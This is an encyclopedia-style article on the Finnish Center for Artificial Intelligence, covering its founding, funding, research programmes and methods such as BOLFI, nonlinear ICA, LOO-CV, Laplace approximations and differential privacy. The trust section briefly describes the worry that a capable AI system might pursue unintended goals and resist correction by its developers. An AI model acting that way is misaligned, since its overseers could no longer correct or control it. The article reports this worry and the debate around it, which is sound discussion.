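# The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) and machine learning research in Finland

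## How FCAI was founded and organised, 2017 to 2022

The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a research centre in the Helsinki region. Aalto University and the University of Helsinki started it, and VTT, the state-owned Technical Research Centre of Finland, joined as the third founder in 2018. Most of its work is in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. *FCAI*, a short profile by the Research Council of Finland, the country's main public funder of basic research, stresses the centre's expertise in probabilistic modelling and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Samuel Kaski, a professor of computer science at Aalto, became its director, and Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki became its vice-director.

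FCAI is loosely organised. In practice, it is a common research agenda, with some money for hiring, shared by university groups that also have their own projects. Every AI researcher at the three founding organisations is welcome to join, according to FCAI's question-and-answer page. About 70 professors and their groups contribute, according to a count FCAI published in or after 2022.

### The tradition before FCAI

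Finnish machine learning was known abroad long before 2017, mainly through Teuvo Kohonen of Helsinki University of Technology, which became part of Aalto in 2010. In 1982 Kohonen published the self-organising map, a neural network that sorts data without labels. The map is a grid of nodes, each holding a list of numbers as long as one data item. For every item x, the algorithm finds the node whose numbers are closest to x, then moves the numbers of that node and its neighbours on the grid slightly towards x. A node's numbers m become m + αh(x − m), where α is the step size and h shrinks with the node's distance on the grid from the closest node. After many rounds, neighbouring nodes hold similar numbers, so a table with dozens of columns becomes a flat picture on which similar items lie close together. Kaski's 1997 doctoral thesis was about exploring data with these maps.

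Erkki Oja, at the same university, worked with Aapo Hyvärinen on independent component analysis, a method of recovering separate signals from mixtures of them. For example, two microphones in a room with two speakers each record a blend of the voices. If s stands for the voices and A for the mixing weights, the recordings are x = As, and only x is known. A sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. An algorithm can therefore recover the voices by searching for the combinations of recordings that look least like a bell curve, though it can't determine their order or original loudness. Hyvärinen and Oja's FastICA algorithm of 1997 made this search quick, and brain researchers still use it to remove eye blinks from electrical recordings of the scalp. Two later FCAI coordinators, Harri Valpola and Antti Honkela, wrote theses at the same university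 on probabilistic versions of this kind of problem. Their work is one link between Kohonen's and Oja's laboratory and the methods FCAI now favours.

### Two universities, then VTT

FCAI built on the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), a joint institute that already provided much of what a shared centre needs. The University of Helsinki and Helsinki University of Technology signed a contract to set up HIIT in 1999. Aalto renewed the contract in 2015, and Aalto and the University of Helsinki support the institute on an equal footing. In a twenty-year history of HIIT, Myllymäki, its director at the time, wrote that FCAI began as one of the institute's research programmes. Before FCAI was founded, HIIT already coordinated joint recruitment of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and supported a weekly machine learning seminar.

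The decision to establish FCAI came in March 2017. Two months later, Kaski was on the steering group preparing a proposal for Finland's national AI programme (FCAI, *Academy Professor Samuel Kaski takes part in shaping Finland's AI future*, 2017), so planning for the centre and the programme overlapped. Aalto University (2017) announced the centre on 25 October, and operations began in early 2018. Myllymäki took part in the preparation as head of HIIT.

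Companies were part of the plan from the start. Aalto University expected a first group of them to contribute money, time and expertise, and pointed to start-ups that had already come out of research in the region, such as Curious AI and Etsimo. VTT, which does applied research for industry, joined in June 2018. FCAI wanted its business contacts and its experience of putting technology to use, which the universities had less of. Tua Huomo, an executive vice-president at VTT, took charge of the centre's industry and society network. In April 2019 VTT's chief executive, Antti Vasara, chaired the first meeting of an advisory board on impact. FCAI's *Prestigious board of advisors to support the impact of the Finnish Center* lists the chairman of Nokia, a venture capitalist and a director general from the economics ministry among the board's members.

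### The flagship grant and the €250 million

FCAI owes its national standing to the Research Council of Finland (called the Academy of Finland in English until 2023), which chose it as one of the first six clusters in its flagship programme. The programme gives a few research clusters special status and several years of funding, on the condition that their work matters to society as well as to science. The University of Helsinki's *Significant boost for AI research from the Academy of Finland* put the grant at €8.3 million for four years from January 2019, with a possible four-year extension, and the centre's total budget over the eight years at around €250 million.

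The extension was not automatic. The Academy of Finland's *Flagship Programme call for 2nd four-year term* warned that funding could rise, fall or stop altogether after an interim evaluation. An international panel then interviewed the flagships and rated their activities excellent, and the Academy of Finland renewed all six in 2022. FCAI's share was just over €11 million to the end of 2026. The funder confirmed only half of that at once and left the rest for a decision in early 2025, according to FCAI. (The aims of the second term, and FCAI-X, the successor that the Council selected in November 2026, belong to a later part of the story.)

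Together the two grants come to about €19.3 million, just under 8 per cent of the announced €250 million. FCAI's question-and-answer page gives a lower share for 2019–20, when flagship money was about 3 per cent of total funding. Spread evenly, the first grant was worth about €2.1 million a year. If that was 3 per cent, the total was nearly €70 million a year, more than double the average of €31 million implied by the eight-year budget. Slow hiring at the start would explain some of the gap, and so would a wider count of which projects belong to FCAI, but the page does not include the amounts used to calculate the percentage.

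As for who pays the remaining nine-tenths, neither the flagship announcement nor the question-and-answer page divides the total by payer. Individual grants give a partial answer:

- Two private foundations, the Technology Industries of Finland Centennial Foundation and the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, gave FCAI €1 million for a software toolbox that would let companies build AI systems without deep expertise, as Aalto University's *Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence and research groups from Aalto received €1.4M* reported.
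- A poster by FCAI (2019) for its programme on AI in society lists five projects already under way. The Kone Foundation paid for two of them and the Finnish Cultural Foundation for one. A fourth had money from Finland's Strategic Research Council, and the fifth had an ordinary project grant from the Academy of Finland.

The last item means that the 8 per cent understates the Academy's contribution, since the Academy also funded FCAI researchers through its normal competitions. The poster also suggests an interpretation of the €250 million budget. FCAI works "through a large project portfolio", according to its question-and-answer page, and at least some of those projects had their own funders and start dates before they joined the centre's programme. The €250 million is therefore probably closer to a forecast of what the member groups would raise and spend than to a fund the director controlled.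 The flagship grant was the part FCAI could direct. Over 90 per cent of it went on hiring new researchers for the common agenda, and the rest on joint activities such as events.

### Three objectives and seven programmes

An early version of FCAI's research plan, on its old website, lists three weaknesses of existing AI and makes addressing each one an objective.

Data efficiency means learning from few examples. Deep learning had done best on well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, but a hospital may have only forty patients with a rare disease. The second objective, trust and ethics, covers reliable results, privacy, fairness, and resistance to attackers who try to manipulate a model or steal information from it. The third, understandability, means that people should be able to see how a neural network reaches its output and how uncertain that output is, and that the system should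 have some model of its user's goals and abilities.

Myllymäki gave a strategic reason for this choice in FCAI's announcement of the flagship decision, saying that Europe's best prospects lay in understandable and trustworthy AI that uses data effectively. Myllymäki disagreed with the many people who thought Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China, arguing that current methods solved only certain problems. The old website also gave an economic motive, repeating a forecast that AI could lift Finland's GDP by €20 billion by 2023 and promising that FCAI would be the international hub this required.

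Seven research programmes divide the work. The table follows the list that FCAI published in or after 2022.

| Programme | Subject | Coordinating professor | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile probabilistic AI | Tools for building and checking probabilistic models | Aki Vehtari, Aalto | All three |
| Simulator-based inference | Learning from data with the help of simulations | Jukka Corander, Helsinki | Data efficiency, understandability |
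| Next-generation data-efficient deep learning | Neural networks that need fewer labelled examples | Arno Solin, Aalto | Data efficiency, understandability |
| Privacy-preserving and secure AI | Protection of personal data and defence against attacks | Antti Honkela, Helsinki | Data efficiency, trust and ethics |
| Interactive AI | Systems that infer what their users believe and want | Antti Oulasvirta, Aalto | Trust and ethics, understandability |
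| Autonomous AI | Machines that plan and act safely over long periods | Ville Kyrki, Aalto | All three |
| AI in society | Social and ethical effects of AI | Petri Ylikoski, Helsinki | Trust and ethics, understandability |

The programmes changed little. FCAI's list from September 2019 has the same seven. Five had been running since earlier that year, and the other two, on autonomous AI and AI in society, were still starting up. Six of the seven had the same coordinators, while Valpola and Alexander Ilin led the deep learning programme before Solin took over.

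The "Highlights", a parallel set of programmes that applied the research in particular fields, changed more. FCAI began with five. One of them, a digital assistant to guide people in Finland to services, merged into the AI in society programme in 2022. Another shifted its focus from the urban environment to atmospheric science, and FCAI added a sixth, on sustainability. FCAI also contributed to public education, most visibly through the free online course Elements of AI.

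Two of the programme descriptions use language familiar from AI safety research, though their settings are narrower than that language might suggest. Oulasvirta's programme, on assistants that work out what a person is trying to do, aims for AI systems that "align their objectives with us". Kyrki's is about the safe operation, over long time horizons, of machines that run on their own. No programme on the list focuses on AI systems that deceive their developers or resist correction. The parts of FCAI's work that are relevant to those problems are tools made for other purposes: measures of uncertainty, defences against attack, and models of users.

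### Priors, posteriors and small samples

Most of these programmes share one method, probabilistic modelling. A probabilistic model describes how the data could have come about and assigns probabilities to whatever is unknown. The probabilities before seeing the data are called the prior, and those after taking the data into account are called the posterior. To get from the prior to the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing these data if that possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

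Suppose doctors try a new treatment on three patients and all three recover. The average recovery rate is 100 per cent, which no doctor would believe. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the true rate can only be 30, 50 or 70 per cent, and that 30 per cent is the most likely, based on experience with similar treatments.

| True recovery rate | Prior | Chance of three recoveries in three | Product | Posterior |
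|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.0162 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.343 | 0.0343 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.088, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. After three patients, the low rate is much less probable than before, but the results don't clearly favour either 50 or 70 per cent. Averaging the three rates, weighted by the posterior, gives a fourth patient a 54 per cent chance of recovery.

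This suits scarce data for two reasons. The prior adds knowledge from outside the sample, which matters most when the sample is tiny. The result is a probability distribution, so a doctor can see that the evidence is limited and may decide to treat more patients before drawing a conclusion.

An obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the prior. A doctor who began by giving all three rates equal weight would put the fourth patient's chance at 63 per cent instead of 54, and three patients are too few to show which is right. The difference shrinks as data come in. If 21 of 30 patients recover, the two starting points give 66 and 68 per cent. But with small samples, which FCAI set out to handle, a badly chosen prior can lead to serious errors. So can a model that leaves out the true value, as the table would if the treatment cured 90 per cent of patients. Computation is the other difficulty.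 Three possible rates can be worked through by hand, but a model with thousands of unknowns has too many combinations for any computer to list, so researchers have to approximate the posterior. Much of the work in Vehtari's and Corander's programmes is about making good approximations and detecting bad ones.

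## Probabilistic methods for scarce data and stated uncertainty

Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown. Calculating it for the three patients who recovered took one multiplication per rate. Many models in biology and physics have a likelihood that nobody can calculate, even though a computer can run the model in seconds.

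### Choosing which simulations to run

Elina Numminen and colleagues faced this problem in 2013, when they modelled how the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* spreads in day-care centres. Their model has three unknowns: the rate of infection within a centre, the rate of infection from outside, and how easily a carrier of one strain picks up another. The data were samples from 29 centres, each taken at a single moment. Simulating one history of infections and recoveries is easy, but computing the likelihood would have meant summing the probabilities of every history that could have ended in that snapshot, and in continuous time there are infinitely many.

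Likelihood-free inference therefore compares simulated data with real data instead of calculating the likelihood. A researcher picks values for the unknowns, simulates data, reduces both the simulated and the real data to a few summary statistics, and measures the distance between them. Values that give small distances are plausible. This method wastes many simulations, because most values drawn from a broad prior produce data very different from the real data.

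Gutmann and Corander (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models*, proposed using each simulation's result to help choose where to run the next. Their method, BOLFI, starts with a handful of runs and fits them with a Gaussian process, in effect a flexible curve with an error band. For any values θ of the unknowns, this gives a predicted distance μ(θ) and a standard deviation s(θ), which is small near values already tried. BOLFI then runs the next simulation at or near the θ with the lowest μ(θ) − ηs(θ). The weight η grows slowly as simulations accumulate.

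Suppose η is 2. A candidate with a predicted distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 4, while one with a predicted distance of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 1. BOLFI picks the second, despite its larger predicted distance, because the prediction is so uncertain that the actual distance could be much smaller. After the last run, with no more simulations, BOLFI uses the fitted curve to approximate the likelihood of θ as the probability that the distance would fall below a small threshold.

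On the day-care data, the standard method needed about 2.2 million simulations and 4.5 days on a cluster with 200 cores. BOLFI used 1,000 simulations and took an hour and a half on a desktop computer. The two gave similar average estimates, but BOLFI's intervals were wider and therefore more conservative.

Gutmann and Corander's other headline figure is for the Ricker model, which describes how an animal population rises and falls. They report that BOLFI needed 150 simulated data sets rather than 100,000, a 667-fold reduction. Each step in both counts averaged over 500 simulated series, so the ratio holds, but BOLFI actually used 75,000 simulations. This is within the range given in a recent survey, *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (Soldát and Šmídl, 2026), which reports that likelihood-free inference usually takes 1,000 to 100,000 simulations even on simple test problems.

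BOLFI has limits that its inventors stated at the outset. It concentrates on the most plausible values, so it describes the tails of the posterior less well. Its basic form can handle only a few thousand simulations, because the computation needed to fit the curve grows with the cube of their number. It also has trouble finding the region where distances are small when there are many unknowns. Later work has eased some of these limits. *Misspecification-robust likelihood-free inference in high dimensions* (2020) builds on BOLFI for models with many unknowns, and *Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free cosmological inference* (2018) reports recovering a posterior "even far in its tails" with 6,000 simulations.

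The method has spread largely through software. Lintusaari, Vuollekoski and colleagues (2017) presented ELFI, a Python library in which the user describes the prior, simulator, summaries and distance as a network of connected parts. Any inference method in the library can then run on that network. ELFI stores simulator output, so a researcher can change the summaries without running the simulations again, and the simulator can be written in another programming language. In 2018 ELFI was the only general-purpose package with BOLFI. *An Extendable Python Implementation of Robust Optimisation Monte Carlo* (2023) builds a different method on ELFI. *Calibration-guided data fusion* (2025) applies BOLFI to the dynamics of viruses and lists earlier uses in plasma physics and models of human decision-making.

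By 2026, however, the field had shifted towards neural networks trained on simulations, which *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes as the emerging default. A researcher runs a large batch of simulations once to train the network, which then returns a posterior for each new data set almost immediately. BOLFI starts again for each data set, so its remaining advantage is with slow simulators and a single set of observations. Even there, it may use more simulations than necessary. Soldát and Šmídl found that reducing each run to one number, the logarithm of the likelihood, discards information that would have saved simulations. They studied simulators whose likelihood can be evaluated, which BOLFI does not require, but BOLFI also reduces each run to one number, so the criticism probably applies to it too.

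### When hidden causes can be recovered

BOLFI assumes that scientists already know which quantities to estimate, whereas independent component analysis, which Hyvärinen has worked on since the 1990s, is used to discover them. Linear methods such as FastICA treat each recording as a weighted sum of hidden causes. Real mixing is often nonlinear. A camera image, for example, depends on the light, the pose and the object in ways that no weighted sum captures. In the nonlinear case, the recordings are x = f(s), where both the function f and the causes s are unknown.

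Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone isn't enough to recover the true causes from a nonlinear mixture. The problem has infinitely many solutions, and they "have no trivial relation with each other" (*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, 2021). For example, a nonlinear method can stretch each of two true causes until its values follow a standard bell curve, then rotate the pair by any angle. Two independent standard bell curves remain independent after a rotation, so every angle gives a new pair of "independent causes" that explains the recordings perfectly. At 45 degrees, each false cause is an equal blend of the true ones. The linear version avoids this problem because it cannot do the stretching.

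Extra information can rule out the false solutions. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assume that each observation comes with a second observed quantity u, such as the time of the recording. The causes must be independent at any given u, and their distributions must change with u. In the example of the 45-degree blends, both stretched causes might have variance 1 in the first minute, and the blends are independent. In the second minute, the variance of one cause rises to 4. The covariance of the blends is half the difference between the variances, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and the false solution fails. If both variances had risen to 4, the blends would have stayed independent, so the theorem requires u to affect the causes in sufficiently different ways.

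The method trains a neural network to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. To do that well, the network must learn how x varies with u. With unlimited data, its internal features match the true causes, except that their order is arbitrary and each may be on a distorted scale.

This result requires unlimited data, a serious limitation for a centre that set out to handle scarce data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither this result nor a related one from 2020 shows users how much data is enough. It derives bounds for finite samples, as *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) had begun to do. In another line of work, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) drops u and instead requires the mixing to be sparse, so that each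 cause affects only part of what is observed.

The 1999 result also matters for interpreting neural networks through their internal features. Two networks can fit the same data equally well even though the features of one are blends of the other's. A feature that looks clean and varies independently of the rest may still correspond to nothing outside the network. One test is to train the network several times from different random starting points and see whether the same features reappear. If they don't, their labels deserve little trust. Features that do reappear are stable but could still be wrong, since the training method may favour the same blend each time. The positive theorems offer only limited reassurance, because they cover networks trained in a particular way on data with a suitable u, and nobody has shown that large language models meet those conditions.

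### Testing a model on data it has not seen

Vehtari's work starts from a more modest question: which of two models predicts better? Scoring a model on the data used to fit it flatters the model. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by removing one observation, fitting the model to the rest, recording how probable the model made the missing observation, and repeating the process for all n observations. The total is an estimate of the expected log predictive density, or elpd:

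elpd = log p(y₁ | all data but y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | all data but yₙ)

A higher logarithmic score is better, and confident mistakes lower it sharply. A forecast that gave a probability of 50 per cent to what happened scores −0.69, while one that gave it 1 per cent scores −4.6.

Refitting a slow model thousands of times, leaving out one observation each time, is impractical. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, showed how to approximate the results from a single fit. Bayesian software represents the posterior by a few thousand random draws of the unknowns. To approximate the posterior without observation i, each draw gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability it gives to observation i, so draws that fitted this observation well count for less. The method is weakest when an observation is unusual, because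 a few draws may give it a probability near zero, and their weights then dominate all the others.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling stabilises those weights. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces each with the value the curve predicts for its rank. In its later version, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) does this for the largest 190 weights from 4,000 draws. The curve's shape parameter, k, also indicates whether the estimate is reliable. If k is 0.5 or more, the raw weights have infinite variance. If it is 1 or more, they have no finite average either, and more draws will not help in practice. The *loo glossary*, part of the documentation for the widely used Bayesian software Stan, treats estimates as reliable if k is below the lower of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is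 the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.67. A high k also identifies the observation responsible, which may be a typing error or a sign that the model is wrong. The remedy is to refit the model without that observation or to use a model that copes better with outliers.

In this example with made-up numbers, models A and B predict whether each of 200 patients will recover. The table shows the probability each model gave to a patient's actual outcome when fitted without that patient's data.

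| Patients | A's probability | B's probability | Log A − log B, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.405 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.511 |

The elpd is −157.6 for A and −165.4 for B, so A leads by 7.8. The standard error of that lead is the square root of n times the variance of the per-patient differences, which is √(200 × 0.2025) = 6.4. If the error follows a bell curve, A has about an 89 per cent chance of being the better predictor, which is only suggestive evidence. With 800 patients in the same proportions, the lead would be 31.2, the standard error 12.7 and the chance over 99 per cent.

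The differences for individual data points are often more useful than the total. Vehtari and colleagues compared two models of whether households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells would switch to a neighbour's well. One model used the arsenic level and the other used its logarithm. The logarithmic model scored 16.4 higher, with a standard error of 4.4, and almost all of the gap came from 10 to 15 households with very high arsenic that had not switched.

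Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) tested the standard error on simulated data sets for which the right answer was known, in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, a study with FCAI flagship funding. They found that the standard error was often too small when the models made similar predictions or when there were fewer than about 100 observations, and that outliers could bias the comparison itself. The check is therefore least reliable on small samples, where FCAI's methods are supposed to help most.

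In 2026, loo, the software package that does the calculations, added warnings based on these findings. It now reports the probability that one model is worse than another, and flags the comparison if there are fewer than 100 observations or the elpd difference is below 4. The flags are needed because this probability can be misleading. In the discussion under *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a user compared two nearly identical models, with an elpd difference of 0.1, and the package reported a probability of 1.00 that one was worse.

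In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari and Bockting (2025) show that outliers can obscure a difference between models. Using the reaction times of 18 people limited to three hours' sleep a night, they tested whether a model should let each person slow down at a different rate. With normally distributed errors, leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO-CV) tentatively favored the model with separate rates, by 14 with a standard error of 9.7. A few extreme reaction times had inflated the noise in the model. With an error distribution that tolerates outliers, the lead grew to 45 with a standard error of 8.6.

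### Making a trained network less sure of itself

Cross-validation estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source as its training data. A model with an excellent elpd can still fail on unfamiliar input, where neural networks often assign high probability to wrong predictions. This is partly because training produces a single setting of the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network, even though many other settings would fit the data about as well.

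Solin's group at Aalto works on adding the missing uncertainty estimates to neural networks after training. A common tool for this is the Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that peak. It then approximates the posterior with a bell curve centred on the peak, which is narrower in directions where the data constrain the weights more tightly.

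A network might give a scan a score of 2 for "tumour", which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88 per cent. If the network's weights have a bell curve over them rather than fixed values, the score has a variance v, and averaging over it gives roughly the probability for a score of 2/√(1 + πv/8). For a familiar kind of scan, v might be 0.1, and the probability stays at 88 per cent. For a scan unlike the training data, v might be 20, and the probability drops to 66 per cent. "Tumour" is still the more likely answer, but the lower probability would give a doctor reason to check the scan again.

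Two papers from the group extend this to larger models. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025), Li, Klasson, Solin and Trapp replaced the usual averaging over many sampled networks with a single pass that carries means and variances through the layers. They tested it on image models and on the language model GPT-2. In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024), Baumann, Li and colleagues worked on CLIP and SigLIP, which turn an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and judge the match by the angle between them. They put a bell-curve distribution over the weights of the last layers only and derived a formula for the resulting uncertainty in the match, without retraining the models. The probabilities were better calibrated, meaning closer to how often the model was right, and the uncertainties helped to choose which images to label.

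Critics can fairly call such approximations crude. For a network with 100 million weights, the full table of curvatures would have 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers ignore most of the links between weights or apply the approximation only to the last layers. A single bell curve also leaves out very different settings of the weights that fit the data equally well. With the last-layer shortcut, if the earlier layers turn a strange image into the same numbers as an ordinary one, the network will be equally confident about both.

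The usual reply is that the practical alternative, a single setting of the weights, assumes no uncertainty about them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), proved that in a common type of two-class network, even a bell curve over only the last layer's weights keeps confidence from approaching 100 per cent far from the training data. Users can also measure calibration on held-out examples, whether or not the approximation is faithful. This is a good defence for routine use, where the held-out examples resemble the inputs the network will receive, but a much weaker one for rare or deliberately misleading inputs. Vehtari's k could in principle test the bell curve against the exact posterior, since the importance weights it examines can come from any approximation. With millions of unknowns, however, these weights are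 usually so uneven that almost every network would fail the test.

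## Privacy, security, robustness and interpretable models

FCAI's trust objective covers deliberately misleading inputs, privacy, fairness and the theft of information, and its *Our mission* adds that the use of AI should be "ethically sustainable". Most threats in these areas come from people, such as a snooper who wants the training data, a competitor who wants to copy the model, or a developer who never checked how the system treats minorities. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI fear instead that a capable system will pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist correction. A model could do this even if it leaked no data and withstood every altered image. The two concerns overlap, since a model that outsiders can steal or manipulate is also harder for its developers to control.

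### What FCAI researchers say about wider risks

FCAI's public discussion of risk has mostly concerned effects on society. FCAI Society, a group of researchers and artists set up in early 2018, held that developers should assess ethical concerns at the start of a project. FCAI reported that the group met the ethics group of the government's AI programme in November 2018. Later FCAI news items featured Jaana Leikas on ten things to watch out for as AI develops, and the sociologist Aleksi Knuutila on deepfakes and algorithms that amplify political messages.

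Teemu Roos, the best-known voice on human extinction from AI, is sceptical. He is a computer science professor at the University of Helsinki and leads FCAI's AI education programme, according to *Teemu Roos*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In September 2026 the Finnish news agency STT reported an expert's view that recent warnings of humanity's destruction may be an information operation by technology giants. The expert is almost certainly Roos, because the newspaper Suomenmaa's version of the story, *Uhkaako tekoälyn kehitys oikeasti ihmiskuntaa?* (2026), carries a portrait of him taken two days earlier.

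This fits Roos's earlier statements. In an old, undated University of Helsinki article, *Artificial intelligence is not smart yet*, Roos argued that people exaggerated the pace of AI development, because a program that wins at chess has only been optimised for chess. That was a fair description of programs at the time, but it doesn't fit today's general-purpose models, so it gives little support to scepticism now. The argument about motives is separate. Companies can gain from talk of danger, because it makes their products sound powerful and may lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. But a self-serving warning can still be true, and some of the people who warn of danger have nothing to sell.

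Other Finnish researchers are divided on existential risk from AI. *Talking existential risk into being* (2024), by Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen at the University of Turku, treats the argument about existential risk as part of the hype around AI. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher outside FCAI, took the danger seriously much earlier. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), which Sotala wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, reviews proposals for limiting the danger, from regulation to constraints built into the systems.

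### A limit on what a release can reveal

Privacy is the part of FCAI's trust objective with the most exact definition. Let M be a computation that includes some randomness, and let X and Y be two data sets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr(M(X) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(Y) ∈ E)

So adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

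Suppose an attacker knows every other record in a hospital's data set but isn't sure whether Maria's is there. The hospital publishes one differentially private result. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that her record is included change by the ratio of the result's probability with her record to its probability without it, which is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, can therefore end with a belief of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

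| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the definition guarantees Maria almost no protection against this attacker, though the method may still protect her well in practice. The definition also does not stop the attacker from learning general facts. If the study shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Maria smokes learns something about her health, whether or not she took part.

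The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise. One person can change a count of patients by at most 1, so random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. With ε = 1, this noise barely affects a count of 3,000 patients but makes a count of three nearly useless. This is a problem for FCAI, which specialises in small samples. However, FCAI's *Privacy-preserving and Secure AI*, an early description of Honkela's programme, argues that strong privacy will ease the shortage of data by encouraging people to share more of it. Both effects are possible, but the second depends on whether hospitals and patients actually share more data.

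### Counting the privacy cost of training

A neural network learns through thousands of small adjustments to its weights, and each one can reveal something about the training data. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, picks a random batch of records at each step, caps the influence of each record and adds Gaussian noise. The total privacy loss, ε, is difficult to calculate. If the estimate is too high, developers add more noise than they need, which makes the model worse.

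Bell-curve noise cannot quite meet the definition above, because very rare outputs can be far more probable with Maria's record than without it. Researchers therefore add a small allowance δ, for example one in 100,000, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

Adding up the privacy loss from each step gives a safe upper limit, but it can be much higher than necessary. Take 100 releases of a statistic, each with noise ten times as large as one person's greatest effect. If each release gets a hundredth of the allowance, its ε is about 0.45, for a total of 45. The exact figure for all 100 together is 4.4. The sum is so much higher because it is calculated as if every release goes as badly as possible for Maria, when in fact the noise will sometimes make her presence in the data look more likely and sometimes less.

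This example has an exact formula, but training on random batches doesn't. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019) showed how to calculate the privacy guarantee numerically in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*. Their method starts from the privacy loss of an output t, which is log(f_X(t)/f_Y(t)), where f_X and f_Y are the probability densities of t with and without Maria's record. Since t is random, so is the loss. The losses add up over k steps, so the distribution of the total loss is found by combining k copies of the single-step distribution, an operation called convolution.

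Repeated convolution is slow, but the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm from signal processing, turns it into multiplication. The group's "Fourier accountant" divides the range of losses into a fine grid, transforms the single-step distribution, raises each entry to the power k and transforms the result back. If ω(s) is the resulting density of a total loss s, the allowance needed for a given ε is

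δ(ε) = ∫ (1 − e^(ε−s)) ω(s) ds, over all s greater than ε

Repeating the calculation with Maria's record removed instead of added gives a second value, and the larger of the two is the guarantee. Only losses above ε contribute to these values, and those just above ε contribute little.

In the group's experiments, this gave tighter limits than earlier methods, shorter computing times, or both. The grid introduces small errors. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, gives strict upper and lower bounds on the true values, so users no longer have to trust that the errors are negligible. For the binomial mechanism, one method of adding noise, the better accounting reduced the noise variance needed for equal privacy by up to 75 per cent compared with existing bounds, which corresponds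 to halving the typical size of the noise.

### When a model reveals who was in its training data

The ε guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every record but one. Real attackers know less, and many developers train without differential privacy, so Honkela's group also measures what a plausible attacker could find out. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers built by adapting a large pre-trained network to a new task using a sensitive data set.

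The main test was the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which tries to determine whether a particular image was in a model's training set. The attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, some with the image and some without. A model usually fits images from its own training set slightly better than others, so the two groups give the image different scores. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group's scores, runs the image through the real model, and checks under which curve the resulting score is more probable.

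Average accuracy would be a poor measure of the danger, because an attack that is usually wrong can still identify a few people with near certainty. The researchers therefore fixed a low false positive rate (the share of non-members whom the attack wrongly accuses) and measured how far the true positive rate exceeded it. This excess is the attacker's advantage, and it followed a simple rule, where S is the number of training examples per class:

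log(advantage) = −β log S − constant

In a simplified model that classifies each image by comparing it with the average of its class, they proved that β approaches ½. With S examples per class, an image makes up 1/S of its class's average, so its effect on its own score shrinks as 1/S. The random variation in the score from one training set to another shrinks only as 1/√S. The attacker's signal therefore weakens relative to the noise as 1/√S, and four times as many examples halve the advantage. If an attack correctly identified 1.1 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent with 100 examples per class, the advantage would be one percentage point. With 10,000 examples per class, it would fall to a tenth of a point.

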